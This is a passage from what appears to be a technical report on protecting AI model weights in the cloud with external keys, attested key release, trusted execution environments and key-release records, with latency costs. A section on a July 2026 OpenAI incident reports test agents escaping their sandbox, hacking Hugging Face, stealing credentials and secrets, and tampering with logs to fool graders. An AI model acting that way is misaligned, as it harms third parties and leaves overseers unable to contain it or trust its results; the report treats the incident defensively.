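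Replacing the wrapping key does not lock out someone who has kept the data key *d*. When a customer changes the wrapping key on a disk, Google encrypts the same data key under the new wrapping key. To make a leaked *d* useless, the developer has to encrypt the weights again with a new data key and delete every copy encrypted with *d*. These steps do not protect weights that a thief has already copied.

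To cut off a running model, a customer therefore has to do three things besides withdrawing the key: stop the servers, detach their disks and wait for any cached keys to expire. It gives most of these orders through the provider's control systems and relies on the provider to carry them out.

Google's own staff have described the remaining trust more accurately than the short claim does. In *Trust Google Cloud more with ubiquitous data encryption*, Lee and Saboori wrote that external keys protect data at rest and confidential computing protects data in use, but that customers "still need to trust the cloud provider" when data moves between those states.

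Providers also put other barriers around ordinary machines. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite the Nitro System as an example, which AWS designed so that its operators cannot access what customers run. AWS includes this guarantee in its service terms, and the security firm NCC Group has reviewed the design. That should count for more than an internal rule about who may log in. But the barrier works the same way no matter who holds the wrapping key, and the developer cannot use the key-release record to check it.

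### Releasing the key only to an attested machine

The main reply to these objections is to change who receives the data key. The key manager releases *d* only to a machine that passes attestation, rather than to the provider's KMS, and that machine decrypts the weights itself.

The machine has to run a trusted execution environment (TEE), an area whose memory the hardware blocks all other software on the machine, including the provider's, from accessing. A confidential virtual machine is a TEE that contains a whole virtual machine. The hardware also measures the software inside the TEE by computing a hash of each component as it loads. In one common method, it combines the hashes in a chain, like the one for a key-release record, into a final value *M*, which changes if anyone changes a component.

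The exchange that Pattern Labs and Anthropic propose, together with a freshness check from NVIDIA's *Required Capabilities*, a set of requirements from the chipmaker, works like this:

1. The server downloads the encrypted weights *C* and the wrapped data key *e*, and copies them into the TEE.
2. The TEE generates a temporary pair of keys. Anyone can encrypt with the public key *q*, but only the private key *s*, which never leaves the TEE, can decrypt the result.
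3. The TEE opens an encrypted connection to the developer's key manager, which sends it a random number *n*.
4. The hardware signs a statement containing *M*, *q* and *n* with its own signing key *t*.
5. The TEE sends the signed statement and *e* to the key manager.
6. The key manager checks the signature and the random number, and compares *M* with its list of approved software.
7. If everything matches, the key manager unwraps *e*, encrypts *d* with *q* and returns the result.
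8. The TEE recovers *d* with *s* and decrypts the weights.

In the notation used for the other designs, the TEE sends and receives

*A* = Sign(*t*, (*M*, *q*, *n*))

*y* = Encrypt(*q*, *d*)

*A* includes *M* to keep out machines with unapproved software, and the random number to stop an intruder from reusing a genuine statement saved from an earlier load. The signature also covers *q*. Otherwise, software outside the TEE could forward a genuine statement but substitute its own public key, and the key manager would encrypt *d* for the intruder.

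The provider's network and storage carry *C*, *e* and *y*, but the provider lacks the key needed to decrypt the weights from them. S3 or Cloud Storage never receives *d*, so it has no copy to cache. In the example, the developer could use one data key for all 500 files and expect 200 key releases, each to a particular attested machine.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that encrypting too much data under one key can exceed a cipher's safe limits, and that this is more likely with model weights because they are so large. AES-GCM, for example, can encrypt at most about 69 gigabytes in one operation. Files of 4 gigabytes are well within that limit, but the software must use a new initialization vector for each file it encrypts under the same key.

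### Google's external-key option for confidential machines

Google announced a version of this exchange in 2021 under the name ubiquitous data encryption. It combines an external key with Google's confidential virtual machines, and Thales was the first key manager vendor to support it. Thales' *Google Cloud External Key Manager Resources* describes four ways to use it. In the one that best fits finished weights, the developer's software encrypts the files on the developer's own premises and has the key manager wrap the data key. The developer then uploads the files to Cloud Storage, and the key manager unwraps the data key only for an attested confidential virtual machine.

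The software on the virtual machine is the Split-Trust Encryption Tool, or STET, which works with Google's standard program for copying files. Thales' *Google Cloud EKM UDE APIs* sets out how it obtains a data key:

1. **Begin session.** The tool opens a connection to the key manager with TLS 1.3 and receives a session number.
2. **Handshake.** The two sides finish setting up the connection. Everything they send afterwards is encrypted between the virtual machine and the key manager.
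3. **Negotiate attestation.** The tool lists the kinds of evidence it can supply, and the key manager replies with the kinds it requires.
4. **Finalize.** The tool sends the evidence. If the key manager accepts it, it links the session to the properties that the evidence establishes.
5. **Confidential unwrap.** The tool requests the data key, and the key manager checks the session against the policy for that wrapping key before it answers.
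6. **End session.** The tool closes the session.

Lee and Saboori say that decryption fails if the same program runs on an ordinary virtual machine. But in Thales's product, it fails only if the developer has turned on the requirement that decryption use a confidential virtual machine. That setting is separate from the one for encryption, and "none" is one of the possible kinds of evidence in step 3.

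Whether attestation is required also affects location limits. Thales lets an administrator restrict a key to certain zones, projects and named machines, but enforces these limits only when a confidential virtual machine makes the request. If the administrator leaves attestation optional, the limits don't apply to less-protected machines.

Thales also documents a plain unwrap command for these keys. The command accepts a Google login and a reason code, and its documentation does not mention attestation. Thales says that Google uses it only for health checks. A developer should test whether the command can unwrap a real data key from an ordinary machine. If it can, an attacker could use it to avoid attestation.

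The key manager here handles *d* itself, unlike in the double-encryption design. Google Cloud's *Split-trust Encryption Tool* notes that the operator of a single key service could decrypt the data if they also obtained the encrypted files.

Google's answer is to split the data key between two key services, one inside Google Cloud and one outside, using a method called Shamir's secret sharing. For two services, the tool picks a random number *u* and computes two shares:

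*f*₁ = *d* + *u*

*f*₂ = *d* + 2*u*

The arithmetic is in a finite field, so the numbers wrap around and either share alone reveals nothing about *d*. With both shares, the virtual machine can compute

*d* = 2*f*₁ − *f*₂

Each service wraps one share and releases it under its own policy. Someone who controls Google's key service, or a dishonest employee on the developer's key team, still needs the other party's share. This restores double encryption's protection against the developer's own staff without giving *d* to the storage service.

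The option is less ready for use than the standard external key. An earlier version of Thales's instructions labelled it a technical preview for evaluation outside production. Google Cloud publishes the tool's code with a notice that it "is not an officially supported Google product". A developer could build on the design but would have to maintain more of it themselves than with a normal cloud service.

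### A measurement in place of a reason

With attestation, the key manager decides whether to release the key based on the hardware's measurement of the software, rather than on a reason code or caller name that an intruder in the provider's systems could choose. In NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, the model owner likewise releases the key because the workload has proved which image, hardware and policy it is running, not "because a VM asked for it".

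The developer can weigh an approved measurement *M* with the same ratio as a reason code, where *T* is again a theft through the provider's systems:

P(*M* | *T*) / P(*M* | no theft)

For a reason code, this ratio could be close to 1, because a thief can choose the code. But if the hardware works and its signing key is secret, a thief who runs a program that copies the weights cannot choose *M*. The thief could run the approved software, but it would load the weights into protected memory and would not release them. An approved measurement therefore makes theft by this route much less likely.

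The record also becomes more useful, because it can show that a machine with a valid hardware signature, running a particular version of the loading software, obtained the data key at 02:00:03. NVIDIA's requirements include logging both the attestation and the key release, without recording the keys, the weights or what users wrote. Such an entry still doesn't show why somebody started the machine or what the software did with the weights afterwards, though the developer can infer the latter from the software's code.

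The measurement's independence depends on who controls the signing key. The evidence Thales lists includes measurements from a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a component that stores and signs them, and the log of what the machine loaded as it started. On a Google virtual machine, Google's software supplies a virtual TPM. Its signature is good evidence when the attacker has stolen a customer's login, but weaker evidence when the attacker controls Google's infrastructure.

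Recent AMD and Intel processors can sign statements with keys that the chipmaker certifies, and NVIDIA requires evidence from both the main processor and the accelerator. A developer worried about the provider can trust these signatures more than one from the provider's own software. The developer has to trust the chipmaker instead, but the chipmaker is a different company and doesn't need to store the weights.

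### What an approved measurement leaves open

Attestation confirms which program a server is running, but that program may still be unsafe. If the approved program has a flaw that lets a caller read its memory, every server running it will pass attestation and still be vulnerable. The program has to decrypt the weights, so Pattern Labs and Anthropic want all parties to be able to inspect its source code and confirm that the finished program matches it. One way to confirm the match is a reproducible build, in which two parties compile the same code separately and get identical files. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also recommend removing every component the program does not need.

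NVIDIA's *Workload and Model Lifecycle* adds that the image should not allow interactive administration, and that any emergency access should require separate approval. An administrator who could log in to a running server could copy the weights from protected memory without changing the original measurement.

The developer has to maintain the list of approved measurements as carefully as the software. If version 7 of the loading program has a serious flaw and the developer replaces it with version 8 but leaves version 7's measurement on the list, an intruder can start the old version, pass attestation, receive *d* and use the flaw to extract the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave" (an enclave is another name for a TEE). To prevent it, the developer has to remove the old measurement promptly. The developer must also refuse machines in debug mode,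 because debug mode lets outsiders inspect the protected memory.

Where the key service runs matters too. Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places:

| Location of the key service | Main advantage | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| The cloud provider's own KMS | Built-in support for attestation | A thief with a stolen administrator account, or the provider itself, can get round the policy |
| The developer's own machine elsewhere | The provider cannot edit the policy | The developer has to build and connect it securely and check attestations correctly |
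| Inside the TEE on the provider's machine | The key never leaves protected memory | The service is difficult to build, and some TEEs have no suitable permanent storage |

In the paper's example for the provider's KMS, an attacker takes over the developer's AWS administrator account, finds the encrypted weights in S3, looks up which key protects them, edits that key's policy to allow decryption without attestation, and opens the files. An external key manager prevents this because its rules are stored outside AWS. Attestation and an external key work better together than either does alone because the external key keeps the provider from changing the rule, and attestation gives the key manager better evidence to check than the provider's assurance.

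For the most dangerous models, however, RAND's recommendations point to the third location. At its two highest security levels, RAND wants the key to be generated and stored inside a TEE, partly so that the developer's own staff cannot use it. A key in the developer's office does not satisfy this. But if the key service moves into a TEE at the provider, wrapped data keys no longer have to leave the provider's building, and the developer no longer receives the requests it needs to keep an independent record. The developer could have the TEE send out a log, but the provider could cut the connection. An external key manager running in a TEE outside the provider's cloud might satisfy RAND's recommendation and preserve the independent record, but it would take more engineering.

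For especially dangerous models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic also suggest keeping the key service offline and connecting it only when a server has to load the weights. This limits when an intruder can request a key, but does not protect weights already in memory.

### Support on AI accelerators

A large model's weights have to reach the accelerators, so protecting only the main processor's memory is not enough. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe several ways to extend the protected area. An accelerator with its own TEE can receive encrypted weights and decrypt them itself, so the rest of the server only passes on data it cannot read. Alternatively, a TEE on the main processor can decrypt the weights and encrypt them again for the accelerator. If the accelerator has no such features, the server can reserve it for the TEE, but the weights then travel between the two chips unencrypted. Pattern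 Labs and Anthropic call this last arrangement "not airtight".

NVIDIA has the most extensive published support for confidential computing. Its *Confidential AI Solutions* lists the feature on its last three generations of data centre chips, Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin. On the Blackwell HGX B200 and HGX B300 systems, NVIDIA supports confidential computing across up to eight chips together and encrypts the links between them. It reports that models run at up to 98 percent of their normal speed with the protection on. This is the maker's best figure, so a developer should measure the speed of its own model.

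The eight accelerators in an HGX B200 have roughly one and a half terabytes of memory in total, too little for the two-terabyte model in the example. A model spread over several such systems has to send data across links outside the protected group, and its developer would have to encrypt those links separately. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design does not cover connections between accelerators.

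NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72 removes this limit for most models by treating a whole rack, with 72 accelerators and 36 main processors, as one protected area. In January, CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026) reported that NVIDIA's partners would begin offering the system in the second half of the year. A developer with older hardware does not benefit until the machines are replaced.

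The feature also covers only NVIDIA's chips. On Trainium chips or TPUs, a developer such as Anthropic would depend on protections that Amazon or Google designed. Those might be technically sound, but the provider would make the chip, own the building and host the weights, so the developer would have no independent party to vouch for the measurement.

Google's external-key option has a related gap. The evidence in Thales's instructions describes the virtual machine and how it started, but none of it comes from an accelerator. A developer could close the gap by having the loading software check the accelerator's own signed statement before requesting *d*. Because the key manager has measured the loading software, the key manager can rely on that check if the code performs it correctly.

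### Physical access

TEEs protect memory well against other software, but less well against someone with physical access to the machine. In 2025, academic researchers showed that such an attacker could defeat the memory protection in recent Intel and AMD servers, and in some cases recover the keys that sign attestation statements. Both companies replied that these features are not meant to stop such physical attacks.

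The reply is reasonable as a description of the product, but it leaves the developer with a problem, because the cloud provider owns the building and its technicians handle the servers every day. Pattern Labs and Anthropic include physical attacks and tampering before installation among the risks that a confidential inference system inherits from its hardware. RAND's top two levels call for TEEs that resist physical attack, which is more than the chipmakers promise.

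The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body, has the more modest aim that reading protected data should not be "an economically or logically viable attack", and Pattern Labs and Anthropic adopt the same aim. Having to modify a server inside a guarded building probably makes an attack unviable for most customers' data. But an expensive attack can still be worthwhile if the target is model weights that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to produce.

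A stolen signing key does more damage than the loss of one machine's memory. Its holder could sign a statement containing an approved *M* and their own public key, and the key manager would send them *d*. The thief might not even need the server the key came from. A developer can reduce this risk by accepting statements only from individual processors it knows it has rented, and by rejecting any whose signing key the maker has withdrawn. If the thief used the key of one of those rented processors before anyone noticed the theft, the developer's record would show an approved machine loading approved software.

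## Which weight thefts the record would reveal

A developer that suspects a theft will check its key-release record, but whether the record would reveal the theft depends on how the thief reached the weights. For each route, the developer needs to know whether the theft required a new key release, whether the entry would have looked unusual, and whether the developer could have refused the request.

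The cases below assume that the external key protects every stored copy of the two-terabyte model, that each of the model's 500 files has its own data key, and that the developer keeps the record where its cloud provider cannot reach it. With a looser setup, more thefts would leave no entry in the record.

### Thefts that need no key release

A thief who copies only the encrypted files leaves nothing in the record. In an ordinary download, S3 decrypts the file before sending it, which requires a key release, so the thief would have to get the encrypted files another way, such as from a discarded disk or one of the provider's backups. If the developer encrypted the files itself before uploading them, anyone with permission to read the bucket could copy them in encrypted form, and only the provider's storage log would show it.

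The developer has lost little at that point, because the thief still needs the data keys to read the weights. If the thief asked for them, the developer's key manager would receive requests for a model load that nobody had planned, and the developer could refuse them all.

However, the encryption has to stay secure for as long as the weights are worth stealing. ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026) reports that unreleased models from the two companies separately found weaknesses in some of the mathematical problems used to encrypt information online. That description fits public-key encryption better than AES-256, so a wrapped data key is probably safe.

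Releasing keys to attested machines carries more risk here, because the data key travels to the machine under public-key encryption. Someone who had recorded the message and had the encrypted files could read the weights if the public-key method were later broken. In the AWS and Google designs, a recording of the key manager's reply would yield only a data key still encrypted by the provider. A developer that uses attested release should therefore choose a post-quantum method, which is meant to withstand quantum computers, for both the machine's key pair and the connection.

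An intruder on a server that has already loaded the model doesn't need a key release either, because the weights there are already decrypted. The record's last entries for that server date from when it started, perhaps weeks earlier. Those entries are accurate, and the developer had good reason to approve the key releases they describe.

The record would still help investigators a little. If each group of servers has its own role, the entries show which groups have held unencrypted copies of the weights, so investigators know where to search first. The entries cannot show which server the intruder was on, or whether the weights left it.

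### Requests from inside the provider

The record is most likely to expose theft by a provider employee who opens stored weights through support tools. At Google, the employee's request should come with one of the codes for staff access, and Google Cloud adds the detail "TAM Support" when the customer's account management team started the work. A support code is suspicious if the developer has no open support case, and a strict policy would have refused the request anyway. At AWS, the rule for the weights key would refuse the request because the caller would not be the loading role.

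This depends on the employee using the normal tools, and on the developer refusing Google's catch-all code for technical faults.

An intruder who controls the provider's key service can make a request look like any other load, with the right role and an approved code. The developer then has to look at the timing and number of requests, which it can check against its own plans:

unexplained releases = releases in the record − 500 × (planned loads + known restarts)

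Suppose the developer starts 200 servers, its own deployment system counts three restarts, and the record shows 102,000 releases. The 203 planned loads and restarts account for 500 releases each, or 101,500 in total. The remaining 500 are enough for one complete copy of the model. In practice, failed downloads and retries will also leave a remainder, so the developer has to learn what a normal remainder looks like. The developer could have refused the extra requests if they came outside a planned load, but probably not if they came during one.

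An intruder who controls the storage service could steal the weights without adding any requests to the record, because the data keys and the weights pass through that service during every genuine load.

The best-documented intrusion of this kind is the 2023 break-in at Microsoft's Exchange Online. In May and June, a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 got into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), a US government inquiry, found that the group had used a signing key Microsoft created in 2016 to make its own login tokens, so Microsoft's systems accepted the intruders as valid users. Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021 but delayed doing so.

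Staff at the US State Department discovered the intrusion. The department had paid for a licence that included a log of access to mailbox items, and its staff had written their own alert rule for that log. The rule had raised false alarms before, and the new alerts could have reflected normal activity, but the staff investigated and contacted Microsoft the day after they first saw something odd. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board, only Microsoft could identify most of the other victims.

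A thief who had a similar signing key and wanted model weights protected by an external key could have forged a token to impersonate the developer's loading role. The provider would then have sent the key manager an ordinary request in that role's name. The developer would have had a log entry for the request without paying for a premium log. But much like the State Department's alerts, the entry would have seemed odd only to someone who asked why a server was loading the model at that hour.

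The State Department's log came from Microsoft, so the case is better evidence for customers reading their logs than for keeping independent ones. It does show one weakness of relying on the provider, though. Microsoft dated the start of the intrusion to 15 May, but the Board heard that it might have begun earlier, because that date reflected a standard practice of keeping logs for 30 days. When the Board reported in March 2024, Microsoft still did not know how or when the group had obtained the key.

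A developer can keep its own record for years because the entries are small. At about a kilobyte each, the 100,000 releases for a full load take up only 100 megabytes.

### Stolen credentials and the OpenAI incident

A thief who uses the developer's own cloud credentials needs a new key release, but the record's entry for that release contains nothing false. Only the time and number of requests could reveal the theft.

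In July 2026, OpenAI had an incident that shows how quickly this can happen. It was testing the hacking skills of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. Earlier that month, some agents had escaped their isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. On 19 July, agents turned on OpenAI's own research systems. OpenAI's technical report gives these times, in UTC:

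- **12:03:** A security monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual identity-related calls by roles in the research environment.
- **14:43:** Agents stole access tokens from a machine they had taken over and used cloud credentials to read 956 stored secrets.
- **17:37:** Staff began stopping the test runs.

OpenAI's report describes no theft of weights. But if the credentials had also given access to stored weights, the agents could have sent out about 1.3 terabytes, or two-thirds of the model in the example, in the 2 hours and 54 minutes between the second and third events, assuming a connection out of the building of one gigabit per second. A developer that reviewed its key-release record the next morning would have learned of the theft too late to stop it. A rule that refused every load outside the deployment plan would have blocked the theft at the first request.

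Noticing unusual activity helps only if someone acts on it. The monitoring tool had also raised an alert on 27 June, when agents were scanning the research network. Staff traced the activity to the same type of test, but the on-call team advised that the run did not need to stop. The developer should decide in advance who can block the weights key and which entries should block it automatically.

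The 956 secrets included credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. If a developer kept the administrator login for its external key manager in the same secrets service, a thief who read the service could approve requests and perhaps alter the record. The developer should therefore keep that login outside the cloud that the key manager is supposed to check. OpenAI similarly concluded that security controls need to overlap and be independent of one another.

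It also found that its models sometimes tried to erase or tamper with their own outputs and message logs to fool automated graders. None of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors used. A key-release record needs to be kept separate in the same way from anything that can request a key.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta said in the following weeks that their models had also hacked real systems during pre-release testing.

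### Government orders

A developer has much the same interest in knowing that a government has obtained its weights by court order as in knowing about a theft. If the order goes to the provider, the provider can hand over the encrypted files immediately, without a key release or an entry in the record. To hand over readable weights from storage, it needs the developer's key manager to release the key.

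At Google, that request should carry the code THIRD_PARTY_DATA_REQUEST, so the developer would see that it came from a legal demand and could refuse it. Google Cloud also uses this code when legal process from the customer requires Google to access the customer's own data, so the code does not always indicate a government demand. AWS sends no reason, so the entry would not show that a court was involved, though the developer would probably see an unfamiliar caller and could refuse it.

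The law may not allow the developer to keep refusing once it knows about the order, depending on the country and the order's terms. The developer should get legal advice before it writes its policy, because the key manager will apply the policy in a fraction of a second, which leaves no time for legal review of each request.

If the model is running, the provider may also be able to comply by copying the weights from the memory of an ordinary server, which the record would not show. A secrecy order could also prevent the provider from telling the developer. An external key therefore gives the developer a good chance of learning about a demand for an archived model, but a much poorer chance if the model is in daily use.

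An order served on the developer is different because the developer learns of it directly. If the order demands the weights, the developer's own staff would download them using an approved role, and the record would show an ordinary load. The developer can contest the order in court, but controlling the key manager gives the developer no extra power to refuse.

The order might instead demand the wrapping key. With double encryption, the authority would also need the provider's help to decrypt the files. If the developer encrypted the files without the provider's KMS, the authority could decrypt them with the wrapping key alone, without contacting the key manager again. An HSM that does not export keys would prevent the developer from handing the key over, though a court might then order the developer to decrypt the files itself.

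The answer to "Would I have known?" also depends on who in the company is asking. A few lawyers and engineers might know about a secret order while the board, the safety team and anyone else who checked the record would see a load that looked normal. If a vendor or partner ran the developer's key manager and received the order, no one at the developer might know. The developer should ask for a contract that requires the vendor or partner to report such orders when the law allows it.

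### The developer's own key team

Someone who controls both the key manager and its record can approve a request and then delete the entry. The developer's record is therefore little help in detecting a theft by this person, and the provider's log becomes the independent record.

Because of double encryption, the insider also needs access to the developer's cloud account, or an accomplice who has it. At AWS, using that access should leave an unmatched entry in CloudTrail, but the developer would notice it only if someone outside the key team compared the two logs.

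Attested release removes this protection unless the developer splits each data key between two key services run by different people. Without the split, an insider with a copy of the encrypted files could decrypt the weights anywhere, and no provider log would record it.

The developer can also have one team run the key manager and another run the record, and require both to approve changes to the release policy. If an outside auditor receives the record's latest hash every hour, neither team can rewrite older entries without being detected. The key team could still approve a bad request, but the approval would be much harder to hide.

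Insiders are hard to rule out even after a theft. The Cyber Safety Review Board reported that Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses about its stolen signing key, including that an insider had taken the key while Microsoft was creating it. The investigation was still open nine months after the discovery.

### What OpenAI says about its keys

In August, after the July incident and while preparing its next model, Astra, OpenAI listed "enhanced model weight protections and encryption" among its new controls, but did not say who holds the keys. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes stronger isolation, network controls and continuous security testing for research systems, but does not discuss keys for weights.

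OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that encryption and stricter access controls protect the model's checkpoints during internal development and deployment, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists checkpoint encryption among other safeguards. Neither passage mentions an external key manager, and both would be true even if OpenAI's cloud providers held every wrapping key.

OpenAI also began "rekeying" the checkpoints of the research models involved in the incident. The technical report does not specify whether this meant new data keys, which would shut out anyone who had kept an old one, or only a new wrapping key.

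OpenAI may use external keys without saying so, since it has good reason not to tell thieves how it stores its weights. Anthropic's paper with Pattern Labs compares a developer-run key service with other options, but presents it as a proposed design, not a description of how Anthropic protects Claude. The question is different for Google, which runs models in its own data centres and so is both the developer and the cloud provider.

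Vendors are also developing tools specifically for weights. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the Weight Custody Manifest, proposed by the vendor OPAQUE. The manifest's public demonstration used synthetic evidence instead of real chips, so it does not yet prove that the method works in a data centre.

### How much an external key helps

The case for external keys is strongest when a developer considers all its stored copies of a model, including old checkpoints, retired versions and backups. The developer cannot predict whether a thief will use a support tool, a forged token or a stolen role. But all of those routes to the stored weights normally require a key release, so the developer can monitor one point instead of many and refuse access that would otherwise be silent.

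AWS doubts that most customers need the product, but says good reasons to choose it include needing "a secondary, independent audit path" and independent authorisation of each use. It suggests that importing a key into AWS KMS with a very short expiry time might give similar control with less risk to performance and availability. That would limit when a thief could use the key, but it would not give the developer an independent record.

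An external key would help most with weights that no server needs, such as the checkpoints of OpenAI's research models. By 25 July, OpenAI had stopped all training and use of the main model in the incident, and it later moved that model family's checkpoints to restricted storage. If an external key protected such files, the key manager could refuse every request, and even one request would be reason to investigate.

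The same episode shows how easily a developer can lose track of a copy. On 23 July, staff reported shutting down all work involving that family of models. They then found another checkpoint in use and shut it down on 29 July. An external key does not protect a copy if the developer forgets to encrypt it with that key.

The case against begins with the fact that a capable thief can choose which copy to steal. Let *p*ₛ be the chance of stealing the weights from storage without being noticed, and *p*ₘ the chance of stealing them from a server's memory. A thief who knows both chances and can try either route, but only one, will succeed with a probability of

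max(*p*ₛ, *p*ₘ)

Suppose *p*ₛ is 10 percent and *p*ₘ is 8 percent. If an external key reduces *p*ₛ to 1 percent, the thief switches to memory and the overall risk falls only from 10 percent to 8. If *p*ₘ is instead 12 percent, the key does not change the overall risk. Worse, a clean record could reassure the developer while a thief copies the weights from a server.

This argument is strongest for the intelligence agencies in RAND's top classes, which probably have both options. It does not apply to a support engineer whose tools can access only stored files. But the July incident suggests that attackers less capable than intelligence agencies can now get into a server. On 19 July, OpenAI's agents adapted an exploit for a publicly known flaw and gained full control of the machine running their container. That machine was part of OpenAI's research environment, and OpenAI does not report that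 it held weights. Still, a developer should not assume that only a few states can access its servers' memory.

Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different copies of the weights. The first holds for a model that no server is running, because the external key protects every copy. When a model is running on hundreds of ordinary servers, the second holds for any thief who can reach one of them. Memory protection and attested key release would restore some of the external key's protection, provided they also cover the accelerators. If the developer uses several clouds, a thief can choose the one with the weakest protection.

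A developer that starts its servers on a schedule can refuse any unscheduled request for the key. If its software adds and removes servers all day as demand changes, an extra load is hard to spot unless the developer's own system authorises each new server. If staff review the record only once a day, automatically refusing unplanned requests matters more than having the record.

With the careful setup assumed at the start, and with weights on ordinary servers, the developer could expect these answers:

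| Case | New key release? | Would the entry look unusual? | Could the developer refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the encrypted files alone | No | No entry | Not the copying, but any later request for the data keys |
| Provider employee using support tools | Yes | Usually, from the reason code or caller | Yes |
| Intruder in the provider's key or storage service | Yes, unless the intruder takes data keys or weights during a genuine load | Only from the time or number of requests | Yes, outside planned loads |
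| Intruder on a server with the weights in memory | No | No new entry | No |
| Thief with the developer's cloud credentials | Yes | Only from the time or number of requests | Yes, outside planned loads |
| Government order to the provider, for stored weights | Yes, if the weights must be readable | Usually, though AWS gives no reason | Technically yes; the law may differ |
| Government order to the provider, for a running model | No, if the provider copies the server's memory | No new entry | No |
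| Government order to the developer | Yes, if its staff download the weights | No, but the developer has received the order | Only by contesting the order |
| Insider who runs the key manager and its record | Yes, with double encryption | The insider can delete it, but the provider's log may show the decryption | No, because the insider controls the answer |

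## Costs in latency, availability and recovery

An externally held key can stop a thief because the provider cannot decrypt the stored weights without a response from the developer's key manager. The developer's own servers need the same response, so they cannot load the model if the key manager is slow or unreachable. If the developer loses the wrapping key, nobody can load the model from those files again.

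### The latency budget

AWS KMS waits up to 250 milliseconds for the proxy to respond. Google's Cloud KMS waits up to 150 milliseconds, which Google Cloud's *Reference architectures for Cloud External Key Manager* describes as enough for a key manager near the region that sends the request. AWS advises customers to create the key store in a region where a network round trip to the key manager takes 35 milliseconds or less.

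One request can need several round trips. If no connection is open, the provider's KMS uses one round trip to open a TCP connection (the basic link between two machines on a network), a second to set up encryption with TLS 1.3, and a third to send the request and receive the answer. TLS 1.2, which AWS also accepts, normally needs one more, as *API Gateway TLS Performance* explains. If the limit is *L* and a round trip takes *r*, a new TLS 1.3 connection leaves the developer's equipment this much time to do its work:

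*L* − 3*r*

With a round trip of 35 milliseconds, and assuming that the limit includes the time to open a connection, the budget is:

| | Network time | Time left at AWS | Time left at Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connection already open | 35 ms | 215 ms | 115 ms |
| New connection, TLS 1.3 | 105 ms | 145 ms | 45 ms |
| New connection, TLS 1.2 | 140 ms | 110 ms | 10 ms |

In the time left, the proxy has to check the request's signature, apply the developer's rules, write a log entry to disk and get an answer from the key manager. If the HSM is a separate machine, the key manager also has to contact it. Thales' *AWS XKS Performance Summary* recommends at most 25 milliseconds for that round trip. If it takes 25 milliseconds and the key manager is 35 milliseconds away from Google, a new TLS 1.3 connection would leave 20 milliseconds for everything else. A developer that uses Google should therefore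 put its key manager much closer than that. It should also keep idle connections open, because the first requests after a quiet period are the most likely to need new ones.

Distance alone can use up the latency budget. Light in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond. San Francisco is about 3,900 kilometres from northern Virginia, where AWS has a large group of data centres, so a round trip would take 39 milliseconds even over a perfectly straight cable. A developer in California that rents servers in Virginia therefore needs a key manager in the eastern United States.

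Renting a key manager still adds network delay. Fortanix's *AWS External Key Store (XKS)* reports round trips to the vendor's online service of 1 to 20 milliseconds within the continental United States and about 1 millisecond within continental Europe. Round trips from various Asia-Pacific countries to its regional service took 40 to 50 milliseconds, which is more than AWS advises. These figures come from the vendor's own network tests and exclude decryption time.

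### Slow answers become failures

If an external key manager responds too slowly, the provider's KMS stops waiting and returns an error. Google Cloud explains that this time limit prevents failures from spreading to other services that depend on the key. Without it, requests waiting for a slow key manager could pile up until the storage service had no capacity left for anyone else.

The average response time is therefore a poor guide. Suppose the key manager answers in 60 milliseconds on average, but one request in a thousand takes too long. A server that loads 500 files, each with its own data key, will have at least one failure with a probability of

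1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 39 percent

With a single data key for the whole model, the probability is 0.1 percent. If failures are random, retrying each failed request once, with the same chance of success, lowers the 39 percent to about 0.05 percent. But slow responses often come together, for example when the key manager is overloaded, and retries then add to the load.

According to AWS's *Monitor external key stores*, its KMS retries once after a network timeout, so a request can take about 500 milliseconds to fail. AWS's *Troubleshooting external key stores* adds that the error triggers an automatic retry only if the proxy has been reliable over a five-minute period. The developer's loading software should therefore make its own retries, pausing longer after each failure.

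To get a warning before requests start to fail, a developer can set an alarm for responses that take longer than 200 milliseconds, following AWS's *Create CloudWatch alarms for external key stores*. At Google, the threshold would have to be well below 150 milliseconds.

Thales has published the most detailed measurements, from its own tests of an older release of its key manager. A test program on a separate machine sent simulated AWS encryption requests. The request rates below are the highest Thales recorded with 90 percent of requests finishing in under 250 milliseconds.

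| Set-up | Requests per second |
|---|---|
| Key manager with 8 processors and one HSM, all in one laboratory | 1,029 |
| Key manager with 4 processors in Google's central US region, requests from AWS in Virginia, one HSM elsewhere | None of the loads tested |
| The same locations, with two key managers and two HSMs | 406 |
| The same locations, with one key manager that holds the key itself | 590 |
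| Key manager with 16 processors that holds the key itself, in one laboratory | 6,080 |

In the second set-up, the lightest load Thales tested produced 239 requests per second, and 90 percent of them finished within 254 milliseconds. Thales counted this as meeting the limit. In the tests, distance and a separate HSM both slowed requests. The fastest set-up keeps the wrapping key outside a dedicated HSM, which is a poor choice for model weights.

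The 90 percent measure is also too lenient. AWS KMS would abandon most of the remaining 10 percent of requests, so a server loading 500 files could expect up to 50 failures. A developer should ask vendors how long the slowest request in a thousand takes, and measure it on its own network.

### How many releases per second

The providers also limit request rates. AWS's *Request quotas* lists a default limit of 1,800 cryptographic requests per second for each external key store. Standard keys in AWS's northern Virginia region can share an account-wide limit of 100,000 per second.

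AWS's documentation is inconsistent about whether a customer can raise the lower limit. One table lists it as not adjustable, but the text above the table says only the limit for CloudHSM key stores is fixed. AWS's guidance on throttling also tells customers to request changes to the external key store limit from its support centre. A developer should get an answer in writing before relying on a higher limit. The developer can also create more than one external key store, since each has its own limit and AWS allows up to ten custom key stores per account and region.

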